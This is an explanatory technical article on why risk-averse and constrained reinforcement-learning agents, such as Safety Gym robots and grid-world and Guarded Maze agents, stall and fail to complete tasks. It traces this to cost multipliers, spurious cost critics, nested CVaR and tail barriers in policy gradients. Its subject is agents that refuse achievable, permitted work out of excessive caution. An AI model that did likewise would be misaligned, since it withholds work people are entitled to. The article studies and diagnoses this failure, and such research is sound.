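# Overcautious Paralysis in Risk-Averse and Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents

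## What paralysis is and how its causes can be told apart

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour actions that earn more. Where errors could hurt someone or break something, researchers add a second aim, avoiding bad outcomes. Some agents with this second aim stop doing their task. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk to one goal position after another across a floor with danger zones and fragile objects on it. With reward as its only aim, the robot earned 42.04 per episode and incurred a safety cost of 123.30. With the same learning algorithm and a limit of 25 on the cost, it earned 0.06 at a cost of 0.00. The limit allowed a fair number of safety violations, but the robot committed none and made almost no progress towards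 any goal.

Paralysis here means that a trained agent makes little or no progress on a task that some policy could complete. The agent may stay put, oscillate between neighbouring positions, wander, or retreat from the goal. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) states that risk aversion generally makes agents explore conservatively and settle on poor policies, some of which never achieve the goal. Paralysis is hard to study because an agent that is responding correctly to a real danger can look the same as one that is stuck because something went wrong in training.

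### Reward, cost and the price between them

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: in each state $s$ it gives every action $a$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of rewards in it. Many papers discount the sum, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Cost is a separate signal that counts unsafe events, and the cost limit is the amount that the designer allows per episode. Writing $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, constrained reinforcement learning solves

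$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit.

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. The agent will be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe, so paralysis was part of the case for constraints from early on.

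Most constrained algorithms bring a penalty back in but let it move during training. They work with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the adjustable weight on cost. The policy changes so as to raise $L$, while the multiplier follows the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

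with a small step size $\eta$. It rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls while the agent is under it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark that Ray and his co-authors built, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

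Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation and gives an example in which changing it can be enough to make an agent retreat. A drone that relays phone traffic can fly to a busy spot, hover where it is, or return to its charger. Relative to the average action, these bring +5.2, +2.8 and +0.7 in reward and +1.4, +0.2 and −0.5 in cost. Each action's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. At $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 3.8, 2.6 and 1.2, so flying to the busy spot scores highest. At $\lambda = 4$, the value in the book, the same rewards and costs give −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7, so returning to the charger scores highest. (Bista's table nevertheless has the drone hover, with the charger as a fallback.) Bista warns that a multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative, and Ji and colleagues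 note that a high starting value promotes safer exploration but may impede the task.

However, the update rule also works against a lasting freeze. If the agent's cost is zero and the limit is 25, the multiplier shrinks at every update until it reaches zero, and from then on the agent is trained on reward alone. A large multiplier can therefore start a freeze, but something else has to sustain it. In the Doggo experiment the multiplier began at 0.001, so a large initial value does not explain the freeze there, although the multiplier may well have grown during early episodes with high costs.

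During training the agent does not know its true future cost and has to predict it. The cost critic, or safety critic, is a learned function that does this:

$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Bigr],$$

the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. After each step the training procedure moves the estimate towards the cost just incurred plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. An error about one state therefore leaks back into the states that lead to it. The policy in turn shifts towards actions with a high predicted return and a low predicted cost, so a false prediction of danger can steer the agent just as a true one does.

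### Averages and tails

A limit on expected cost makes no distinction between a policy that costs 10 in every episode and one that costs nothing in 99 episodes and 1,000 in the hundredth. For a designer who cares more about the hundredth episode, the usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average outcome over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For a return $X$, where low values are bad,

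$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_X^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile, the value that a fraction $u$ of episodes fall below. For a cost the integral runs over the top of the distribution instead, from $1-\alpha$ to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the measure is the ordinary mean, and a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger risk aversion.

Papers define $\alpha$ differently, and sometimes one paper uses it in two ways within a few lines. McCarthy and colleagues define CVaR as the average over the worst $\alpha$ of costs, but then give a formula that integrates from $\alpha$ to 1, which at $\alpha = 0.05$ would average the worst 95%. Below, $\alpha$ is always the size of the bad tail.

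Some agents maximise the CVaR of their return, where the reward already accounts for accidents. Others maximise expected return while keeping the CVaR of cost at or below $d$. This is the earlier constrained problem with $J_C$ replaced by a tail average.

Either way, the agent needs more than a predicted mean, so distributional critics learn the distribution of possible outcomes. Quantile-based critics output a set of quantiles and learn each one with an asymmetric loss. For the 0.95 quantile of cost, the loss weights a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where only 5% of costs exceed it. Averaging the quantiles in the bad tail estimates the CVaR. The tail also has the least data, since at $\alpha = 0.05$ only fifty of a thousand episodes fall in it.

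### The benchmark robots

Much of the evidence on constrained agents comes from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety Gymnasium. Ray and colleagues built the original with three robots. Point moves in a plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Ji and colleagues added a racing car and a second four-legged robot, Ant.

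The benchmark has three main tasks. In Goal, the robot has to enter a marked circle, after which a new circle appears elsewhere. In Button, it has to touch whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push, it has to push a box into the goal circle. The robot gets a reward for each success and a smaller one for progress towards the target, so a robot that stands still scores about zero and one that drifts away can score below zero. The most common dangers are hazards, circles on the ground that the robot can move through but that add cost while it is inside them. Depending on the task, there are also fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 1 of each task has a few dangers and level 2 has many, and the layout is randomized each episode.

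By default, a step has a cost of 1 if it involves an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Ray and his co-authors ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, which allows unsafe contact in up to 2.5% of steps. The environments have no built-in limit, and the benchmark's designers left that choice to whoever trains the agent, but 25 has since become customary.

Paralysis from caution shows up on these tasks as a return near zero together with a cost well under the limit, as it does for Doggo. A low return alone is not proof of caution. On CarButton1, the level-1 button task for Car, one constrained algorithm in the Safety Gymnasium results ended with a return of 0.68 and a cost of 137.47, more than five times the limit, so its agent was both ineffective and unsafe.

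### Two agents that both stay put

A toy case shows how little an agent's behaviour reveals about the cause of its paralysis. The agent makes one decision per episode. Staying gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of +10, or −100 if there is an accident, which happens with probability $p$.

An agent that maximises its mean return compares 0 with $10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$, and acts as long as $p$ is below 9.1%. For a CVaR agent with $\alpha = 0.05$ the sum is different. While $p$ is under 5%, the worst 5% of episodes contain every accident, and successes fill up the remainder:

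$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{-100p + 10\,(0.05 - p)}{0.05} = 10 - 2200p.$$

This agent acts only when $p$ is below about 0.45%.

Suppose the true $p$ is 2%. The CVaR of acting is −34 and staying gives 0, so the agent is right to stay. If the true $p$ is instead 0.1%, the CVaR of acting is +7.8 and the agent should act. But if its critic estimates $p$ at 2%, the agent still computes −34 and mistakenly stays. The two agents leave identical records, with no action, no accident and a return of 0 in every episode.

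The factor 2,200 is 110 divided by $\alpha$, so as long as $p$ is below 5%, the CVaR agent makes the same choices as a mean-maximiser that overestimates the accident rate twentyfold. An observer therefore can't tell from these choices alone whether an agent is strongly risk-averse with correct beliefs or risk-neutral with an inflated estimate of the accident rate.

An agent with a working critic can still misestimate the accident probability $p$ by chance. Suppose the true $p$ is 0.1% and the agent tries the action 200 times. It has an 18% chance of at least one accident, and a single accident in 200 tries gives an estimated rate of 0.5%, above the 0.45% threshold. If the agent then stops trying the action, it collects no further evidence that could correct the estimate. Chance can also make the estimate too low. At a true $p$ of 2%, an agent has a 36% chance of trying the action 50 times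 without an accident, and will then carry on when it should stop.

### Four causes

Justified caution is inaction that is the best policy under the stated objective and the true probabilities, as with the agent facing a 2% accident rate. Inaction can meet this definition even if the designer dislikes it. If the designer chose $\alpha = 0.05$ without working out the 0.45% threshold, the fault lies in the choice of $\alpha$, and better training would not change the behaviour.

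A spurious cost estimate is a learned prediction of cost that is well above what the agent would actually incur. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that their agent has learned one in the Guarded Maze, a small grid world where it takes neither of the two routes to the goal.

Sometimes an agent is paralysed because it gets no learning signal from success. Either it never samples successful behaviour, or it does but the update leaves those successes out. In the toy case, suppose a CVaR agent still chooses at random and learns only from the worst five episodes in each hundred. If about fifty episodes are stays worth 0, about fifty are successes worth +10 and there are no accidents, the worst five are all zeros. The agent then learns nothing from the +10 successes, and this failure doesn't involve any estimate of danger.

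The remaining cause is a cost-first update, a training step that cuts cost and ignores reward. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes such a step in actor-critic methods (those that train a policy alongside critics), where the policy is updated only to minimise predicted cost whenever the agent violates its constraint. This can produce a safe but useless policy even when the costs are known exactly. For example, if acting causes an accident in 2% of episodes and the limit is one accident per hundred episodes, an agent can meet the limit by acting half the time. An agent that always acts exceeds the limit, so training lowers its probability of acting, regardless of what acting earns, and may lower it almost to zero before the updates consider reward again. Reward then has little effect, because for the usual softmax policy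 the reward gradient is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of acting, and at $q = 0.001$ it is 250 times weaker than at one half. A cost limit of zero, which some experiments on Safety Gymnasium use, makes cost-first updates far more frequent because any cost is a violation.

### Three tests

Behaviour cannot separate these causes, so other evidence is needed. Most of it comes from answering three questions, each named below for convenience.

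The existence test is whether some task-completing policy truly meets the objective. If one does, and it does better than staying still, caution was not justified. In a small grid world, the answer can be computed. In a robot simulator, the practical method is to search for an example, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Published results provide an example for DoggoGoal1, the level-1 goal task for Doggo. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that works out its own penalty at each update, earned a reward of 12.73 at a cost of 12.40. A policy that made real progress at about half the permitted cost was therefore available, so caution was not justified for another algorithm that ended with a reward of 0.13 at zero cost.

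In DoggoGoal2, the level-2 task of the opening example, a policy can do better than standing still and stay within the cost limit, although this is harder to see because none of the eight constrained algorithms earned a return above 0.28. Running the reckless policy with probability one in five in each episode, and the motionless policy otherwise, gives an average return of about 8.5 and an average cost of about 24.7, which is within the limit. An agent with no memory of the random choice could not do this exactly, and no engineer would want a robot that did, but the mixture still beats standing still under a limit on average cost. The same argument holds whenever the limit is above zero, standing still incurs no cost, and some policy makes progress at a finite cost. Under those conditions, complete paralysis is never justified caution. It can be justified under a limit of zero, or under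 a CVaR objective, where the reckless episodes would fill the whole tail.

What the existence test leaves open is which of the other three causes is at work.

The accuracy test compares the critic's predicted cost with the cost realised in rollouts, which are episodes run for measurement. It can expose a spurious cost estimate, provided that the rollouts include the behaviour the agent avoids. A motionless agent incurs no cost, and its critic may predict that correctly; any error would concern the walk the agent never takes. Testing for that error requires making the agent walk, or running a second policy that does, and comparing that policy's costs with predictions for the same policy. The predicted and measured costs must also be discounted in the same way. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting Ji and colleagues used, a cost of 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the critic's target, but counts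 in full towards a limit of 25. Rare accidents also require many rollouts, since at $p = 0.1\%$ a thousand rollouts have a 37% chance of containing none.

A critic can err in either direction. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* is about predictions that are too low, which make the agent reckless because unsafe actions look safe, and so lead to violations. Even when a critic overestimates, the error may not be why the agent stays put. If the toy agent's critic estimates 2% and the true figure is 0.6%, the estimate is more than three times too high, but the CVaR of acting is still −3.2 and staying is still correct.

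The correction test addresses this by correcting only the estimate and leaving the reward, the limit, $\alpha$ and the exploration method unchanged. If the agent then moves, the estimate was preventing it from moving; otherwise, the estimate was at most part of the cause.

Few experiments are that clean. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) comes fairly close with an agent that must cross an island grid without stepping into water. The ordinary agent oscillates between two or three states near its start and fails to reach the goal consistently. When the agent is given information about how safe each state is, it assigns low values to risky states and high values to safe ones, explores efficiently and converges to an optimal policy. This is consistent with the ordinary agent having mistaken safe states for dangerous ones. But the new input changes what the agent can learn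 about every state, and better exploration also brings more successes to learn from. The original problem could have been a missing learning signal, which the extra information fixed indirectly. More generally, the timing of a correction also makes it hard to isolate the cause. Correcting the critic from the first episode changes the data the agent gathers throughout training, but if the correction comes only at the end, the policy may have become too rigid to respond.

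For a single cause acting alone, the expected answers are these:

| Cause | Does a completing policy truly do better? | Does the critic overpredict the cost of completing? | Does the agent move when only the estimate is corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified caution | No | Either is possible | No |
| Spurious cost estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing learning signal | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
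| Cost-first update | Yes | Not necessarily | No |

The bottom two rows are the same, so telling a missing learning signal from a cost-first update requires checking the training record for whether successful episodes occurred, whether the update used them, and what share of training steps ignored reward.

Published benchmark tables seldom show why an agent is paralysed, because they report little beyond final returns and costs, but they sometimes contain a hint. In the original Safety Gym results, Ray and colleagues compared a Lagrangian agent with an unconstrained one that used the same underlying algorithm. The Lagrangian agent kept 35% of the unconstrained return across the six Point tasks and none of it across the six Doggo tasks. Both robots face the same types of danger and the same cost limit, but Doggo has to learn to walk, which it managed without constraints. This suggests that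 the main problem was learning to walk under a cost penalty, rather than a floor too dangerous to cross. Final scores cannot show whether inflated cost predictions contributed.

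## Grid worlds where avoiding the goal is the optimal policy

The existence test is easiest to apply when researchers know every probability in the environment and compute the policy from them. If such an agent avoids the goal, it cannot be because it misestimated the danger, since nothing was estimated. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*. They wanted a risk measure for traders, who care about when profits and losses arrive as well as their total. They also tried the measure on a grid world, where it had effects they had not expected.

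### Waiting beside the goal and diving into the pit

The grid comes from earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel. The agent can move in eight directions, but 8% of the time a random action replaces the one it chose. One green cell ends the episode with a reward of +35, and several red cells end it with −35. Each step that doesn't end the episode gives a reward of −1. There is no discounting, and an episode lasts at most 35 steps.

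The objective is the expected return minus a penalty for unpredictable rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i r_i\Bigr] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i (r_i - \bar r_i)^2\Bigr],$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average reward at step $i$ among the episodes still running at that point, and $\beta$ sets the degree of risk aversion. A loss that arrives exactly on schedule adds nothing to the penalty, whereas an unexpected gain adds as much as an unexpected loss of the same size. Once the schedule $\bar r_1, \bar r_2, \dots$ is fixed, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with altered rewards. Cacciamani and colleagues solved that part exactly by value iteration, which works out the best action for every cell and time step from the known probabilities, and searched numerically for the best schedule.

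At low $\beta$ the agent takes the shortest path. Without noise it enters the green cell on the fourth step, for a total of 32.

At intermediate $\beta$ the agent takes the same risky route through a narrow corridor, but stops short of the green cell, waits for a couple of moves and enters on the sixth step, for a total reward of 30. Waiting makes the timing of the +35 more predictable, but doesn't reduce the danger in the corridor, which the agent has already passed. At least one of the first four moves is random in 28% of episodes. If all of those episodes ran late, an agent that went straight in would get +35 on the fourth step in 72% of episodes and −1 in the rest, a variance of about 260. An agent that always waits gets −1 on the fourth step every time, and by the sixth step most of the delayed episodes have caught up. Once the agent usually waits, entering early earns 36 more than the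 usual reward for that step, and this deviation makes the score worse. Cacciamani and colleagues call this behaviour less satisfactory.

At high $\beta$, the agent heads straight for a red cell and ends the episode, rather than staying in a safe corner as one might expect. Cacciamani and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive but reasonable. They argue that a very risk-averse agent should keep as far as possible from the red cells, but wandering for the full 35 steps gives a total reward of −35 anyway, and occasionally a lower one when noise pushes the agent into a red cell. The agent may as well take the −35 at once, they conclude. This argument compares only total rewards, and heading for a red cell also has some volatility, since a random move can delay the agent.

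The argument also has the agent entering a red cell on purpose, although it is supposed to avoid them. This is consistent with an objective that favors predictability, because a nearly certain loss has almost no volatility, but it would be a poor result for a designer who meant the red cells to represent accidents. The result also depends on 35 steps at −1 happening to add up to the same penalty as a red cell. If the reward per step were −0.1, waiting out the episode would total −3.5, and an equally risk-averse agent would presumably stay in its corner, which is paralysis in the usual sense.

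Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, had already noticed that variance is a poor measure of danger. In their grid, a policy that entered the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that went to the goals. They defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state. Their grid is six by six, with eleven error states along two edges, two goals, and a 21% chance that a move goes in a wrong direction. Even the policy that minimises risk and ignores reward, which they learned with a table of values and did not compute exactly, heads for a goal, because reaching one ends the episode and prevents any further danger. With no time limit, an agent that waits will sooner or later slip into an error state, so waiting is about the most dangerous thing it can do under this definition. In the 35-step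 grid, the time limit eventually ends the danger for an agent that waits.

Cacciamani and colleagues tried to remove the waiting moves by changing the penalty. They first reduced the penalty on large windfalls, on the theory that the agent was avoiding an early +35 because it was too good. For some fairly high values of $\beta$, this produced a longer, safer route that still reached the goal, as one would hope from a cautious agent. But at moderately low risk aversion the agent still made two unnecessary vertical moves, and at moderately high risk aversion it made a horizontal round trip before finishing. A version based on exponential utility removed the round trips but not the vertical moves. An observer would probably mistake the round trip for indecision, or for a training failure like the oscillation in the island grid, but the agent was following the computed optimum.

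### Risk over the episode and risk at every step

CVaR does not penalise good surprises in this way, but it can produce inaction through the way it treats time. Static CVaR applies the operator once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested CVaR applies it at every step, to that step's reward plus the risk-adjusted value of everything after it. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, write the two, leaving out discounting, as

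$$\text{static: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T)$$

$$\text{nested: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(r_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r_2 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r_3 + \dots))\bigr),$$

where each inner CVaR is conditional on the state reached so far.

Suppose an agent has ten independent opportunities to act. Each time, acting gives a reward of 0.2 but has a 2% chance of losing 1, while staying gives no reward, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the agent acts every time, it collects 2.0 and loses 0.2 on average, so the expected return is +1.8.

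Static CVaR depends on how many losses occur in the worst 5% of episodes. Two or more losses occur in 1.6% of episodes, and episodes with exactly one loss make up the other 3.4%. The average loss in this tail is about 1.34, so acting is worth 2.0 − 1.34 = +0.66.

Nested CVaR measures the tail of each step separately. The 2% chance of losing 1 makes up two fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so each step has a risk-adjusted loss of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The steps are independent, so these losses add up to 4.0 over the episode, and acting throughout is worth 2.0 − 4.0 = −2.0. The nested agent therefore stays put for the whole episode, even though acting throughout would cause a net loss in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

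The difference comes from the number of steps:

| Steps on which the agent acts | Expected return | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 | +0.90 | −0.08 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +1.08 | +0.08 | −1.20 |
| 10 | +1.80 | +0.66 | −2.00 |

The two measures are identical for a single step. Over a longer episode, gains on the good steps offset the occasional loss. Static CVaR includes this offset, but nested CVaR leaves it out because it values every step as if that step had gone badly. Gagne and Dayan found the same difference with stages that give a reward of +1 with probability 90% and −1 otherwise. When $\alpha$ is below 0.2, every added stage lowers the nested value, while the static value tends to rise.

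Static CVaR can be more cautious than nested CVaR. Gagne and Dayan also consider a reward of 1 at the end of a chain of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the episode with nothing. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the nested agent values the chain as if each step had a 50% chance of failure, so the reward is worth 0.5 from one step away and 0.25 from two. Under static CVaR, the chance of failing somewhere in two steps is 9.75%, so failures make up nearly all of the worst 10% of outcomes and the reward is worth only 0.025. From three steps away it is worth nothing, and even a tiny penalty for moving would then make staying put optimal. Because a failure ends the episode, no later gains can offset it.

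This may explain an otherwise odd result. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reports early findings by Sui and colleagues on a task in which people inflate a balloon to earn money and lose it if the balloon bursts. In a single trial, static CVaR was more risk-averse than nested CVaR at the same nominal $\alpha$. The balloon task has much the same all-or-nothing structure as the chain.

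### The case for nesting

Despite the ten-step result, researchers nest CVaR mainly for time consistency, which means that a plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent reaches the later steps.

Static CVaR lacks this property if the agent recalculates at each step. The plan worth +0.66 includes acting on the tenth step. By then, the agent's earlier gains and losses are fixed and cannot affect the comparison, so it faces a single step worth −0.2 and does not act. The nested agent would not have acted from the beginning, so its plan does not change.

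Nesting also makes planning easier because nested measures fit naturally into Bellman equations, the step-by-step recursions behind most reinforcement learning. However, a static measure is often easier to interpret, as *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) points out. A designer can readily explain a limit on the worst 5% of episodes, but would find it much harder to explain what the worst 5% of the worst 5%, repeated ten times over, means in practice.

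*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) explains that static CVaR does not split into separate steps like this, and that its best policy generally depends on what has happened so far. In the ten-step example, the agent can improve on +0.66 by stopping once it has collected 1.0 without a loss, but acting to the end if it suffers a loss before then. With this plan, any episode with at most one loss finishes at exactly 1.0, and the static CVaR rises to about +0.73. After five steps the right action depends on the running total, so a policy based only on the step number cannot carry out the plan.

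The standard remedy, proposed by Bäuerle and Ott, is to make the running total part of the state, and several later methods build on it. But according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), most policy-gradient methods for CVaR, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, search only among policies that don't track this total, which is not enough to guarantee the static optimum. The remedy also makes learning harder because, as Luo and Delage describe it, the agent in the enlarged problem gets no reward until the last step.

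Gagne and Dayan used dynamic programming to solve a larger grid with a lava pit along the bottom row between the start and the goal. The nested agent goes straight up to the top of the grid, crosses over and comes down. At the same $\alpha$, the static agent takes more risk near the start and keeps further from the pit towards the end, because it has become more cautious after its early luck. Both agents head for the goal, so nesting causes a long detour here rather than paralysis. A nested agent moves only if the goal is worth more than the accumulated penalty for risk, which it is not in the ten-step example.

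Distributional agents, including some of the learned agents that act on low quantiles, commonly follow a simpler rule. In each state, they compute the CVaR of each action's remaining return, using the same $\alpha$ in every state, and choose the action with the highest value. Gagne and Dayan call this fixed CVaR and note that it can be time-inconsistent. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that the rule can settle on a policy that is optimal for neither the static nor the nested objective, and proposes a modified update to fix this.

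In the ten-step example, fixed CVaR leads to complete inaction even with perfect predictions. On the tenth step acting is worth −0.2, so the agent stays. On the ninth it correctly predicts that it will stay on the tenth, so it again faces a single step worth −0.2, and stays. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step. If the designer's stated objective was the CVaR of the whole episode, this caution is unjustified, since acting throughout is worth +0.66. In that case, the rule for choosing actions optimises something other than the stated objective. The other three causes don't apply, because no cost estimate is wrong, no success is missing from the calculation, and no update ignores reward. An existence test therefore has to use the objective that the designer stated, and a separate check has to establish that the algorithm optimises it.

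### Whether the agent or the objective has failed

Mahajan and Seymour similarly ask whether patients who avoid too much are optimising a pathological objective or applying a poor rule of thumb to a normal one. In their terms, an agent with a risk-sensitive objective finds the correct solution to an approximate problem.

By that standard, the agent that waits beside the green cell and the nested agent that refuses all ten steps have not failed. As with any justified caution, any fault lies in the objective, and whether there is one depends on what the designer was trying to achieve. The waiting moves are hard to defend whatever the designer's aim, since the agent is penalized for two extra steps without becoming safer, and Cacciamani and colleagues responded by changing the objective. The nested agent's refusal is more debatable. If one owner receives all ten payments, refusing them makes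 little sense. If a different customer bore the loss at each step, one customer's gain would not make up for another's loss, and a designer might reasonably want every step to be acceptable by itself.

A fault in the objective can also go unnoticed because the agent is not good enough at optimising it. Cacciamani and colleagues considered another repair, which would let the agent hold part of a reward in reserve for later steps, but that problem was too large to solve exactly. They would have needed their gradient-based algorithm, which trains neural networks. Even without the reserve, that algorithm had trouble finding the slight improvements that the waiting moves bring, so it did not reproduce the fault and they could not test the repair. They point out that this may make such algorithms more practical, since an imperfect optimiser can miss an objective's odd solutions. It also means that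 a trained agent's sensible walk to the goal is weak evidence that its objective is sound.

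## A policy-gradient agent that never learns to reach the goal

An imperfect optimiser can also do harm by missing a good policy that the objective clearly favours. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze with a safe route to the goal. At one stage of training, their risk-averse agent took the safe route in about half of its episodes, but it still ended up with a policy that goes nowhere.

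### The Guarded Maze

The maze is 8 by 8, and the agent starts each episode at a random point in the lower-left quarter. Each step moves it one unit left, right, up or down, with a little random noise, and walls block its way. The agent receives a reward of +16 for reaching the target and −1 for each of the first 32 steps. Later steps carry no penalty, so an agent that never reaches the target ends the 160-step episode with a total of −32. Rewards are not discounted.

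The short route to the target crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. The guard charges a random payment, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. The agent observes only its own location, so it cannot check for the guard before entering. A longer route avoids the zone.

The average penalty for crossing the zone is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, which is less than the agent would lose through the extra steps of the long route. An agent that maximises its mean return should therefore take the short one. At $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR depends only on the worst 5% of episodes, which are the quarter of episodes with a guard that have the largest penalties. These penalties average $32(1+\ln 4)$, or about 76. If the short route takes six steps, its CVaR is about 16 − 6 − 76 = −66, far worse than the −32 for never arriving.

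The measured results are close to this estimate:

| Agent | Behaviour after training | Mean return | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Takes the short route | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | Reaches neither the target nor the guard | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the remedy described below | Takes the long route | 2 | −7 |

By the existence test, the agent's inaction is not justified caution, because the long route scores 25 points higher than staying away on the agent's own objective. The agent is right to reject the short route, though. If that were the only way to the target, never arriving would be the best policy at this $\alpha$.

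### Why the update stops

A policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the actions from better episodes more likely. The risk-averse agent in the maze uses GCVaR, a version for CVaR that Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. At each update it runs $N = 400$ episodes and finds $\hat q_\alpha$, the return of the 20th worst, which marks off the bottom 5%. It then estimates the gradient as

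$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t}),$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. The inner sum is the change in $\theta$ that would make the actions of episode $i$ more likely. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ removes every episode above $\hat q_\alpha$, and the factor $R_i - \hat q_\alpha$ gives the remaining ones their weights.

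These weights are never positive, so the update never directly makes an action more likely. It makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, and other actions gain probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose $\hat q_\alpha$ is −32 and one episode ended at −80 after a large payment to the guard. That episode has a weight of −48, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. An episode that ended at exactly −32 has a weight of zero, and the indicator removes any episode that reached the target. If all 20 of the worst episodes ended at −32, every term in the sum is zero and the policy doesn't change.

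GCVaR can therefore learn to avoid the guard, because episodes with large payments have returns below −32 and get negative weights. Once the batch contains no such episodes, the gradient vanishes.

It would be natural to blame the estimator, which throws away 95% of the data, but the true gradient is zero as well. Suppose a fraction $s$ of episodes ends at −32 and the rest take the long route for a return of +2. Then

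$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \begin{cases} -32 & \text{if } s \ge 0.05,\\ 2 - 680\,s & \text{if } s < 0.05. \end{cases}$$

Reducing $s$ from 90% to 10% raises the mean return by about 27 points but leaves the CVaR unchanged. The CVaR improves only once the failure rate drops below 5%. Above that rate its slope is zero, so a method that follows the local slope is not pushed toward fewer failures.

### Tail barriers and blindness to success

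Greenberg and colleagues call this kind of flat stretch a tail barrier. A policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if all the quantiles of its return up to level $\beta$ are equal. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, all the returns in the tail that the agent optimises are equal, so the CVaR gradient vanishes. Earlier convergence proofs for CVaR policy gradients did not cover this case because they assumed continuous returns, whereas environments with discrete rewards easily produce ties.

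An agent behind a barrier could still escape by luck, if a batch happened to contain very few failures. Then $\hat q_\alpha$ would rise above the barrier and some better episodes would enter the update. Blindness to success is the event that this doesn't happen in any of $n$ consecutive updates. Theorem 1 in the paper bounds the chance of avoiding it for a policy that starts with a $\beta$-tail barrier:

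$$P(\text{not blind}) \le n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For a million updates of 400 episodes each, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is $-2 \times 400 \times 0.2^2 = -32$, and $e^{-32}$ is about $1.27 \times 10^{-14}$. Multiplying by a million gives about 1.3 in 100 million.

With a 25% barrier, about 100 of the 400 episodes in a batch end at the barrier value. The agent escapes only if fewer than 20 do, which is more than nine standard deviations below the average. A batch without an escape leaves the policy unchanged, so the chance of escape is the same in the next batch, and the proof adds up these chances over all $n$ updates.

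Larger batches reduce the bound because $N$ is in the exponent. The share of failures in a larger batch tends to be closer to the true share, so a lucky batch is less likely.

The proof also assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. This was not quite true in the experiment, because the agent used Adam, an optimiser that carries over some momentum from earlier updates. The momentum was not enough to get past the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the momentum came from the same gradients that had pushed the agent towards staying away.

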